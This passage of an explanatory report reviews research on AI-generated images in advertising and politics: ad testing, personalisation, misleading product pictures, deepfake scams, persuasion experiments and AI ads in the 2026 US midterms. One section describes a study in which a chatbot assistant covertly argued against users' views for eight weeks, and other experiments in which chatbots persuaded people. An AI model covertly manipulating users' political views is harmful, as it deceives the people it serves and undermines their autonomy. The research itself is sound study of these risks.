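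*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports a similar pattern, apparently for advertising text. A model rewrote human-written advertisements, and a program used data from past experiments to choose which versions to try on real users. The six best of the 50 finalists were all AI-refined, and the top one got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written one. AI could produce this result without writing better advertisements on average, because choosing the best of many versions helps by itself. In the water bottle example, picking the best of ten equally promising pictures raised the click rate from 1% to 1.15%. A designer who made and tested hundreds of pictures would gain in the same way.

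Without such a search, AI may make little difference. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared advertisements made by pairs of people with those made by people working with an AI agent. The advertisements ran on X for 20 days and received 4.9 million views, and the two groups' advertisements performed similarly.

None of this shows that AI images sell more. Exner and colleagues looked at campaigns that aimed for purchases and estimated that clicks on AI images had 18% higher odds of leading to one, but the margin of error runs from 5% lower to 46% higher. A company that pays for clicks could therefore gain customers, or could just pay for more visitors who don't buy.

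### Tailoring the picture to the viewer

AI can make a thousand versions of an advertisement, so a company could try to show each kind of customer a different one. The idea predates image generators. Cambridge Judge Business School (2019) describes research by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which people preferred images that matched their personality, and reported more favourable attitudes towards brands that used such images and a greater intention to buy from them.

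Later evidence suggests the benefit is small. In a dataset of persuasive images rated by Korean adults, knowing a viewer's values barely improved predictions of their ratings. The kind of appeal mattered far more. Kim and colleagues found that images showing how bad the viewer would feel averaged 5.83 out of 10, while images showing how badly others would think of the viewer averaged 3.73. An advertiser with a limited budget would probably do better to find the right appeal than to work out each customer's personality.

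Experiments with text have had similar results. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), AI advertisements tailored to personality did about as well as human-written ones, winning 51.1% of choices. AI advertisements built on general principles of persuasion won 59.1%.

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran a field test on Meta's platforms. They had language models write advertisements for a travel article, tailored to women, men, young adults or older adults in the United Kingdom. The tailored versions changed the tone, added themes or stressed different parts of the article. The researchers ran these alongside a general version and one with only a picture.

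No kind of tailoring produced a significant overall gain in likes, shares and other engagement. Adapting the language to older adults reduced their engagement from 19% of those reached, for the general version, to 14%. Among women, engagement was 26% for the picture without text, about the same as for the tailored versions (25% to 27%) and higher than for the general text (21%).

In a survey, older adults said the text with adapted language would most appeal to people like them, but it was the only version that clearly did worse in the field. The text may not be the only reason for the field results, because Meta chose which people within each group saw each version.

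When El Fraihi and colleagues let Meta alone choose the audience, tailoring also changed who saw the advertisements. Men made up 62.7% of the audience for the picture alone, but 54.4% when the text used language aimed at women. Language aimed at older adults reduced their share from 14% to 8%, the opposite of what was intended.

Tailoring advertisements to past purchases looks more promising. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned customers of an eco-friendly online shop to one of three WhatsApp advertisements: an AI video in which an avatar spoke about products related to the customer's purchases, a personalised still image, or a general video. The personalised AI video raised engagement by six to nine percentage points over the others. More than 21,000 people took part, according to Zaino, in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*.

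Zaino reports the gain as 9.4 percent over the personalised image and 6.5 percent over the general video, rather than in percentage points. Either way, the general video beat the personalised image, so video seems to have mattered at least as much as personalisation. Each customer also saw only one advertisement, and a talking avatar that draws on a customer's recent purchases may become less interesting with repeated viewing.

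None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see AI-made images that did or did not match their personality. So there is little direct evidence so far to support the fear that AI will find a picture each person can't resist.

### Pictures of things that don't exist

Buyers may not realize that a picture is AI-generated, but it can still show the product accurately. If an advertisement puts a real water bottle on an invented railway platform, the customer still receives the bottle shown. Buyers can be misled when the generator also invents what is for sale, and judging advertisements by clicks does nothing to discourage this. In the New York and Emory experiments, according to The Decoder, clicks and purchase intention were highest when AI made the advertisement and also designed the product's packaging. A company could adopt the new packaging, but if it ships the product in the old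 packaging, it has advertised something it doesn't sell.

Some advertisements on Taboola show how easily AI-generated pictures can mislead buyers in ordinary marketing. The examples from Netzer and colleagues include campaigns headlined "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" and "New Small Electric Car For Seniors", each run with both a human-made and an AI-generated picture. Stable Diffusion 2 had no images of the unsold gazebos, so its picture could show only what a gazebo might look like. Buyers may have found accurate photographs once they clicked.

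Image generators can also be used to give an advertisement a real brand's credibility. Hartmann and colleagues asked for advertisements featuring Red Bull, including a limited-edition mint can. Without special training on the brand, DALL-E 3 reproduced it well enough that people recognised it about as often as in the freelancers' pictures. This is useful to Red Bull's marketers, but also to someone who wants to sell a fake Red Bull drink.

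False images can also mislead buyers about the seller. In 2025, the BBC reported on foreign online shops that posed as small British family businesses, apparently with the help of AI-made images. One jewellery shop presented itself as a Birmingham couple's business, but its returns address was in China. Customers who thought they were supporting local craftspeople received cheap goods. The picture of the supposed owners had led people to conclude that the jewellery was handmade.

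Before-and-after pictures imply that a cream or diet caused the change between them. Even real photographs can mislead if the second has better lighting or a different posture, or if the customer was unusually successful. An AI image generator can invent both pictures and the customer, which leaves no real result to check. A seller can use it to create as many satisfied customers as they want, of every age and build.

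Advertisers already exaggerated before AI. In 2011, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority banned two L'Oréal make-up advertisements because the company had not shown that the retouched photographs reflected what its products could do. AI makes such pictures cheaper and lets advertisers create them without photographing a real face. It is hard to say how much more often buyers now see them, because people don't report fakes they don't recognize.

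### Borrowed faces

Endorsement scams, in which criminals use a celebrity's face to recommend an investment or a product, also predate modern AI. Martin Lewis, a British consumer finance journalist, sued Facebook in 2018 over fake advertisements that paired an ordinary photograph of him with an invented quotation. Deepfakes let scammers replace the quotation with a video in which Lewis appears to recommend an investment himself.

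In March 2025, the *Guardian* and partner newsrooms used leaked files to report that one such business, a call centre in Georgia, had taken about $35 million from some 6,000 people in Britain, elsewhere in Europe and Canada. Deepfake videos and fake news reports featuring Lewis and other celebrities advertised its fraudulent investments. Once people had left their details, staff telephoned them and talked them into paying, often repeatedly, so the callers presumably accounted for a large part of the $35 million. The files don't show how many of these people would have responded to a fake advertisement that used a photograph instead of a deepfake video.

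Official statistics are even less informative about AI. The US Federal Trade Commission announced in March 2025 that consumers had reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024. Of this, $1.9 billion came from cases that began on social media, a category that includes private messages as well as advertisements. The agency sorts reports by the type of scam, how the scammer made contact and how the victim paid. It doesn't record whether the scammer used an AI-generated picture, and most victims couldn't say, so nobody can calculate AI's share of the losses. The true total is also higher, because many victims never report what they lost.

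In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. The projection covered illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fake celebrities, and it included advertisements made without AI. Still, it suggests that scams could already get past advertising review easily enough to support a large trade.

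Meta could probably estimate AI's contribution by checking whether removed scam advertisements with generated faces drew more clicks and complaints than those with real photographs. It has used facial recognition to compare faces in suspicious advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures. This method can catch a misused face whether the scammer generated the picture or copied it from a magazine, but it cannot catch an invented doctor or satisfied customer.

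## Do AI-made political images change minds?

In randomised experiments that ask people for their opinions right after they see a message, AI-made images and videos have mostly worked about as well as older kinds of political message, which usually have small effects. Most evidence about political images comes from such experiments because campaigns can't see how individuals vote, whereas online shops can see whether people who click on an advertisement buy something. Less direct effects, such as distrust of real footage, are harder to measure.

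### One more advertisement

The best baseline comes from the 2016 US presidential election. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 real campaign ads on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. In each of 29 weeks between March and Election Day, they randomly showed some people campaign ads and others a car insurance ad, then asked everyone the same questions. On average, an ad moved opinions of the candidate it praised or attacked by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance even with this many people.

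The researchers found little sign that the small average hid large effects on particular audiences. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to similar degrees. A few individual experiments produced larger effects. The largest shift in the direction an ad intended was 0.43 points on the five-point scale, in the week of October 31, according to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, a list of corrections that leaves the paper's conclusions unchanged. In early May, another ad seemed to backfire by nearly 0.5 points. But among 59 experiments with 1,000 or 2,000 people each, a few will show large effects by chance.

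Some ads may still be much better than others. Coppock and his co-authors estimated that the true effects on voting intentions vary with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, nearly three times the average effect. Hewitt et al. (2024) studied an archive of campaigns' tests of their own ads and concluded that which ads will persuade is hard to predict. Testing therefore helps, mainly for campaigns that can afford to show the winning ads widely. AI gives a campaign more versions to test, but each test still needs thousands of people.

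Results from real votes are much the same as those from surveys. In a randomised field experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), ads that received more than 1.1 million views had only a small effect on the Democratic vote share in the precincts studied.

Deepfakes worry people partly because video seems more convincing than words. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, had 7,609 Americans watch a clip, read a transcript of it, or do neither. The clips were 48 political ads in one experiment and 24 popular videos about Covid-19 in another. People who watched a clip were modestly more likely to believe that the events in it had happened than people who read the transcript. Video's advantage in changing attitudes and intended behaviour was much smaller (about a third as large, according to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*).

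MIT News also reports that the difference in persuasion between video and a transcript was about as large as the difference between a transcript and no information. If so, video persuaded people about twice as much as text did, though neither had a large effect. Participants had to watch or read what they were given, and David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that in a real newsfeed a video might get more attention than text. Neither experiment tested still pictures, which may work differently.

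### The same lie as a video, a recording and a text

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested whether deepfakes fool people more than other lies do. In autumn 2020, they invented a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had sought the Democratic presidential nomination that year, and put it into an imitation Facebook feed. They showed the feed to a representative sample of 5,724 people in the US. Some got the scandal as a deepfake video, and others as a sound recording, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Another group saw an ordinary attack ad, and a further group saw no fake.

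The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the recording 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). The video made people like Warren less, but its effect was not significantly larger than that of the other fakes or the attack ad. So most of the effect seems to have come from the story itself. That is reassuring about deepfakes, but less so about disinformation in general, since about two in five people believed in a scandal that never happened.

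The same people then tried to tell deepfakes from real clips. Only 21% spotted a fake in which Hillary Clinton makes an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, but 89% spotted one in which Donald Trump announces his resignation. Lucas infers that the more scandalous a deepfake is, the less credible it becomes, which limits the damage it can do. A forger could partly get around this by faking something mildly embarrassing and easy to believe.

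These deepfakes are six years old, and current generators make better ones. Better technology could push belief in fake videos above the 42% found here, but it can do little for false text, which was just as believable. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a research review, also describes two experiments in which people rated false messages more vivid and credible as deepfakes than as text, with or without a photo.

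Making a deepfake no longer requires a professional studio. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfake videos on 443 people. The videos planted false memories of invented political scandals and in some cases reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. That is much larger than 0.7 points, but it probably overstates the effect because it is the largest of several results from a small sample. The scandal was also invented, whereas the 2016 ads mostly repeated things voters had already heard. Again, the videos were not consistently more effective than simple text.

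### Ads and flyers made with AI

Campaigns also use AI to make ordinary advertisements that don't fake anything. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that most previous research has been about deceptive deepfakes and voter trust, so there is less evidence about these advertisements.

In one of the largest tests, Higher Ground Labs, which funds political technology for Democrats, had agencies make 15 short video and image ads about abortion in August 2024, with varying amounts of help from AI. It then measured the ads' effect on presidential vote choice among 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states. Its report, *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024), found that ads made with AI sometimes matched human-made ones, and that agencies with more AI expertise did better. AI did not consistently save time or money.

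"Match" is a fairly loose standard. If the researchers split people evenly between the 15 ads and a placebo, about 2,400 people saw each one. With groups of that size, and before any statistical adjustment, chance alone typically separates two ads by about 1.5 percentage points, twice the average effect of an ad in 2016. The test could rule out an AI-made ad doing far worse than a human-made one, but it could have missed one that was half as effective. Higher Ground Labs also invests in the technology it was testing.

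The most direct evidence on still images comes from an undergraduate thesis, *Machine Influence* (Jain, 2026). Jain showed 868 US adults pairs of campaign flyers from a simulated state legislative primary and asked which candidate they would choose. ChatGPT had made half of the flyers and people had designed the rest, but the participants did not know this. A ChatGPT flyer raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 6.7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 3.9 to 9.6. The AI flyers left people more hopeful and less worried than the human-designed ones did, but didn't seem more authentic.

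This is a large effect, bigger than that of the candidate's race or gender in the same experiment. But the experiment compared one flyer with another, so it does not show how many votes a flyer wins compared with no flyer. Participants also had little else to go on, whereas real voters may know the candidates or have heard about them from friends. The human designers may not have been very good, though a campaign that could afford only an amateur designer, as is realistic in a state legislative primary, might still gain from switching to AI. Oddly, the effect was 10.5 points among people who said they were very interested in politics and only 1.5 points, indistinguishable from zero, among the less interested.

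Using AI can also hurt a campaign. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) measured how people in the United States and Britain react when a campaign uses AI to contact voters. Participants rated the source about 0.4 standard deviations lower when it used AI, and said they would be more likely to avoid the campaign in future. These experiments concerned outreach, not images. For advertisements, the evidence comes mostly from tests of AI disclaimers. In a New York University test, a disclaimer made viewers rate the candidate the ad promoted as less trustworthy and less appealing, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

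Higher Ground Labs found no such backlash, perhaps because people can only object to AI if they notice it or are told about it. Even when people disapprove, the party may not lose votes. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies that surveyed more than 7,600 Americans in total. Respondents generally disliked campaigns' use of AI, especially to deceive, but a party that used it deceptively did not become significantly less popular with its supporters or its opponents.

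There is less evidence on whether people share AI images more readily. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* cites an analysis of posts on X about the 2024 presidential election, in which about 12% of the images from general users were AI-made. AI images from the most prolific spreaders tended to get more positive and less toxic replies. However, people who follow such accounts probably already agree with them, and nobody assigned the images at random.

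### Seven minutes with a chatbot

AI can persuade people much more strongly in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the policy. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video, an estimate adapted from an earlier experiment.

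The video's 13.5-point effect is nearly 20 times the 0.7 points that Coppock and his co-authors found for presidential ads. Both teams questioned people right after they watched, so timing doesn't explain the gap. The most likely reason is that many people have never thought much about in-state tuition, while nearly everyone had an opinion of Donald Trump by autumn 2016. Chen and colleagues also counted anyone who moved from neutral to mildly favourable as a new supporter. An effect on a little-discussed policy is therefore a poor guide to how many votes a similar message would win for a famous candidate.

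Conversations with chatbots can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had 14,779 British adults talk to a chatbot for an average of seven minutes. Chatbots that argued for a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, raised the share of people who signed it by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address.

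The versions that changed attitudes most differed from those that got the most signatures. Facts changed the minds of people who did not already support the petition, but most of the extra signatures came from people who did. This matters for political images because much partisan imagery reaches people who already agree with it. Such an image might change nobody's opinion but still prompt some viewers to donate or vote, and an experiment that measures only opinions would miss that effect.

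The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics for money. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, some voters' assistants argued against their opinion on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified assistant, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

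The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This matches the average effect of a presidential ad on a candidate's favourability. The single open conversation moved opinions about ten times as far. The table converts the results into percentage points.

| Experiment | What people saw or did | What the researchers measured | Effect |
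|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock and colleagues | One presidential ad | Voting intention | 0.7 points |
| Chen and colleagues | One video on immigration | Support for the policy | 13.5 points |
| Chen and colleagues | One chat on immigration | Support for the policy | 20.3 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One chat about a petition | Signing it | 12.8 and 19.7 points |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Support for a basic income | 1 point |
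| Velez and colleagues | One open chat | Support for a basic income | 21 points |

The assistant brought up a basic income, the subject of its hidden persuasion, in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to the site to steer people towards economic topics. But lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the assistant more chances to mention it were no more persuaded than the rest. Velez and colleagues suspect that a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

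Neither the strong result nor the weak one can be applied directly to images that people only glance at. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot typically wrote 614 words over seven turns and could answer each doubt as the person raised it. People look at a meme for a second or two, and it can't answer their doubts, so the large effects of conversations probably don't carry over to memes.

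Pictures may still be harmful despite this weak result. The assistant had to wait for someone to mention money or work, whereas a meme appears in a feed whether or not anyone has asked about politics, and a campaign can pay to show it a million times. The makers of a campaign poster also don't have to hide that they want to persuade people. And the assistant was arguing about a policy, while political images are often meant to leave an impression of a person, which a picture of a face may do better than a paragraph of text.

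Conversation may also matter less than these results suggest. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which customised messages and long chats with a bot were no more persuasive than a single basic argument.

### Effects on people who aren't fooled

A fake can hurt a politician even if viewers doubt it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults. Americans watched either a genuine speech or a deepfake in which the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol. Dutch participants watched either a genuine speech by Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, or a deepfake in which he seemed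 to give an anti-immigrant speech.

People found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, since most opponents already rated them about as low as they could. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not restore their opinions of the politicians. In the United States, watching the video a second time lowered opinions further. By the end of the week, the effect had mostly faded in both countries.

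This may be rational. Someone who thinks a video is probably fake, but isn't certain, has some reason to lower their opinion a little.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tried to remove that uncertainty. In their second experiment, which had 275 participants, a fictional local official, John Carter, appeared to admit on video to taking a bribe. Some participants read beforehand that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

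| What participants saw | Average rating of guilt |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, with a specific warning | 0.62 |
| Video with the confession drowned out | −0.29 |

The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. Even people who said they believed the warning were influenced by the confession. However, each of these groups had fewer than 50 people, and Carter existed only in the experiment. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants, who had no other information about him, may have treated the video as a clue that the researchers wanted them to use. Voters usually know more about a real politician and can check what they see.

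People also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real footage as fake. In Barari and colleagues' second experiment, partisans did this most often when a clip embarrassed their own side. One real recording caught Barack Obama hinting at a deal with the Russian president after the election. Half of the Republicans thought it was authentic, but only 20% of Democrats did. Another showed Trump urging Americans to take precautions against Covid-19, and 81% of Republicans but only 58% of Democrats accepted it as real.

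Deepfakes may not have caused much of this. Partisans disbelieved unwelcome news long before AI, and the researchers had asked participants to look for fakes, which would make anyone more suspicious. To measure their effect, researchers would have to compare people who have recently seen deepfakes with people who haven't.

Politicians can exploit such doubts by claiming that a real scandal is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage they gain the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report experiments in which such claims won politicians some support, including from outside their own party. The claims were less believable when the scandal was on video than when it was only reported in text, though this difference may shrink as people become used to convincing fakes. Nate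 Persily of Stanford, interviewed for Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, considers false claims of fakery a greater danger than fakes that people believe.

People could also lose confidence in elections as a whole. Labarre and Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,003 US adults during the 2024 presidential election and 1,059 after it. In both surveys, the more often people reported seeing campaign material they suspected was AI-made, the less confidence they had in the election.

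This doesn't show that AI material reduced their confidence. People who already believe that elections are rigged may be quicker to suspect that a picture is fake, which would produce the same pattern. Something else could also cause both, such as following commentators who keep warning about fraud and deepfakes. And the surveys measured how much AI material people thought they had seen, which would leave out fakes they hadn't noticed and include real photographs they wrongly suspected.

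An experiment can show whether seeing a deepfake causes distrust, at least for one video. In *False failures, real distrust*, researchers showed some people in the United States and Singapore a deepfake about an infrastructure failure. In the United States, the average score for distrust of the government was 3.48 among people who saw it and 3.19 among those who did not, a modest difference that was barely statistically significant. In Singapore, there was no difference. So a single fake can lower trust in government somewhat in some places, but it is not known whether a steady supply of fakes lowers trust in elections.

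### How much do small effects matter?

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study political communication, think people worry too much about AI in elections. Their main point in *Generative AI and elections* is that a false image has to reach people before it can influence them. During a campaign, voters already get more messages than they can take in, so one more is unlikely to make much difference. People who consume the most misinformation tend to look for it because it fits what they already think, and the internet offered plenty of it before AI.

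Simon and Altay also doubt that realism helps much. Someone who wants to mislead voters can take a real photograph out of context, and people judge a picture largely by who shares it. A shaky phone video from the BBC will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger. The results for deepfakes and plain text support this argument, as does distrust of AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) suggests that AI ads may backfire with ordinary voters and mostly entertain influencers who already support the candidate, though it says this is speculation.

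These experiments may understate the effect of real campaigns, because most of them measure the effect of seeing one message once, while campaigns repeat their messages for months. Coppock and colleagues point out that the effects of many ads could be highly consequential if they add up. The evidence on repetition is mixed. Watching the Pelosi deepfake twice did more damage than watching it once, but the damage soon faded. The effect of hidden persuasion by a chatbot did not clearly grow over eight weeks.

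Small effects can also decide a close race. Suppose 100,000 people vote, half of them see an image, and it makes 0.7% of those viewers switch from one candidate to the other:

50,000 × 0.007 = 350 switched votes, which changes the margin by 700

That is enough to decide some local elections. But the effect would have to last until people vote, and the other candidate can publish images too.

Local elections also tend to be the ones voters know least about. Simon and Altay accept that AI-made content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate, and Jain's flyers did well in a contest of this kind. Cheap AI makes it easier to produce professional-looking attacks for such races. A Republican strategist quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) says candidates for lower offices and local political groups already use AI.

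Averages can hide effects on small groups as well. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that studies of social media often find no effect because they average over everyone, while campaigns aim at particular people. Coppock and colleagues looked for differences between groups and found little, but they studied opinions and voting intentions. A campaign doesn't need to change anyone's opinion to keep its opponents' supporters at home.

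Private messaging groups are the hardest place to study because researchers can't see what circulates there. The sender is often a friend or relative, so the trust in sources that Simon and Altay describe helps the forger. In 2018, a video that spread on WhatsApp in India seemed to show a child being kidnapped. It was a Pakistani child-safety film with the explanation at the end cut out. Mobs killed people they mistook for kidnappers. No AI was involved, so the case is better evidence about messaging groups than about image generators.

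For famous candidates in national elections, the evidence favours Simon and Altay. Voters have firm opinions of these candidates, and researchers have tested many messages about them without finding large effects on the vote. Simon and Altay's case is weaker for an unknown candidate in a county election, where a convincing fake might be the only thing many voters ever see about that person. The experiments described here did not track real votes in such a race, so it is too early to be confident either way.

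## What did campaigns do with AI imagery in the 2026 US midterms?

The midterms of November 3, 2026 were the first in the United States in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads. Republicans and their allies paid for most of them, often to attack a Democrat, and most of the ads did not mention AI. The best-known examples are videos, though they use the same devices as posters and memes. James Talarico, a Texas Democrat and one of the main targets, won his Senate race, but nobody knows how many votes he would have got without the ads.

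### From 33 ads to 220

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising, published its first count of AI-made ads in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It updated the count in September, in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and again in October. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the October details and adds that the group had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 campaigns.

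| Count | Ads | Spending | Republican sponsors | No AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 52% of ads |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 69% of ads, 78% of spending |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | More than 70% of ads |

To find the ads, the researchers followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and looked for AI visuals in the advertising they were already tracking. These methods work best on conspicuous fakes. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, cites an ad from Maine's race for governor in which a Republican candidate holds a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. A generated handshake used in place of stock footage will usually go unnoticed. No federal rule requires campaigns to disclose that such footage is AI-generated, though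 some do so voluntarily, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

Even a close look may not settle whether AI made an ad. The Texas Tribune (2026) examined an ad showing Wesley Hunt, a Republican candidate in the Texas primaries, in a polling place. Its reporters pointed to blurred signs, an oddly folded flag, slightly unnatural movements and excessive polish. But many ordinary campaign ads are also too polished, and detection software makes mistakes.

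The true number of AI-made ads is therefore higher than 220, perhaps much higher. But the ads spread more slowly than the count suggests. In May, the project's staff had only just begun checking ads for AI themselves, while the September count included ads they had flagged and confirmed, so some of the 131 ads added over the summer may already have been running in the spring. Still, 20 of the first 33 had appeared since the beginning of April, so much of the growth was probably real.

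The same change in method affects the figures on disclaimers. Between May and October, the share of ads without a disclaimer rose from about half to more than 70%. Sponsors may have begun disclosing less, or the researchers may have got better at finding undisclosed ads. Either way, 70% is probably too low, because ads that disclose their use of AI are much easier to find. The September percentages imply average spending of about $550,000 on each ad without a disclaimer and $350,000 on each ad with one.

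These amounts are estimates by the tracking company AdImpact of what sponsors spent to run the ads on television and online, not what the ads cost to make. The full amount spent running an ad counts even if only one shot was made with AI, while a meme that supporters share for free adds nothing to the total. The amounts therefore measure how widely sponsors showed the ads, but are almost no guide to how much AI imagery they produced.

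After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. Deck credits Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, but does not say who compiled the figure. It could well be a continuation of the Wesleyan count, since another $50 million in the last three weeks of the campaign is plausible and Deck's comparison with 2024, "more than 3,000 times", fits the Wesleyan figure for that year.

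The 90% figure is harder to explain. For the Republican share of ads to rise from 81% to 90%, sponsors would have had to release about 200 more ads after October 11, all of them Republican. The figure seems more likely to be the Republican share of spending, which was already 88%, or to come from a different way of counting.

Even $187 million for identified AI ads is only roughly 2% or 3% of total ad spending. By late October, that total had passed $7 billion according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), and $10 billion according to an AdImpact estimate reported in Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

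### Why mostly Republicans?

Democratic sponsors accounted for only 11% of the ads in the September count and 14% of the spending. The rest came from independents and groups without a clear party.

Republicans had more money for advertising in general, but the difference was far too small to explain their 88% share of AI ad spending. In Senate races between September 28 and October 11, they accounted for about 58% of the two parties' spending, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). They also relied more on outside groups, which pay more than candidates do to run an ad, so the 88% may overstate their share of the AI ads that people saw, though probably not by much.

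Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about how their own supporters will react. He thinks Republican voters are more likely than Democratic voters to accept AI because leaders such as Donald Trump promote it. Trump's administration also uses AI imagery in its everyday communication, which Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls "a really normalizing force" in Tuquero (2026), *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*. Linzer's organisation had reported only the previous November that campaigns were wary of AI because they feared a bad reaction.

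This explanation sounds right, but the way the researchers find ads could also widen the gap. If Democrats used AI mainly for crowds and backgrounds while Republicans used it to show opponents saying things they never said, the researchers would find more of the Republican ads. No one has measured this bias, but it would have to be very large to account for a gap of seven to one.

### James Talarico in Texas

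In January 2026, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton was challenging Senator John Cornyn for the Republican Senate nomination. He paid for a 40-second deepfake of Cornyn dancing the "Senate Swing" and the "Washington Waltz" with Jasmine Crockett, who was seeking the Democratic nomination. Deseret News (2026) calls the clip an obvious fabrication. The clip implied that Cornyn was too close to the Democrats, a message viewers could understand without believing the dance was real. Paxton beat Cornyn in a runoff on May 26.

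By then Republicans had already begun attacking Talarico, a state legislator who won the Democratic nomination in March. On March 11, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a video of a synthetic Talarico reading out posts the real Talarico had written on X. He had never recorded himself reading them. The committee had made a similar video in October 2025 from a remark by Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, and defended it by arguing that AI was here to stay and that campaigns should adapt.

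A better defence is that the words were accurate. Campaigns have always been free to print an opponent's posts or have an actor read them. But the sponsor also chooses the synthetic Talarico's tone of voice and facial expression, so someone who wrote a post in anger or as a joke may appear to read it with smug satisfaction.

In June, a conservative nonprofit called Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads about Talarico within several days. In one, he wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. In another, he is a dishevelled street preacher with a sign that says God is nonbinary, and a woman hurries three children past him. The ads appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times, according to Tuquero, but possibly to far fewer people, since one person can see an ad repeatedly. Governor Greg Abbott joined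 in on June 9 with a still picture that appeared to show Talarico as a woman.

Tuquero compared the ads with Talarico's record and found that several started from something he had said. For example, he had compared the southern border to a porch that needed a "giant welcome mat" but also "a lock on the door." The ad leaves out the lock and shows him rolling out a mat in front of a border fence while tattooed men with guns cheer.

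The song goes further by listing "changing the gender of all your offspring" among his supposed favourite things, although Talarico had said in a June 8 interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. The claim that he "loves trans children" comes from a 2023 podcast in which he praised the transgender children who had gone to the State Capitol the day before to speak up for themselves.

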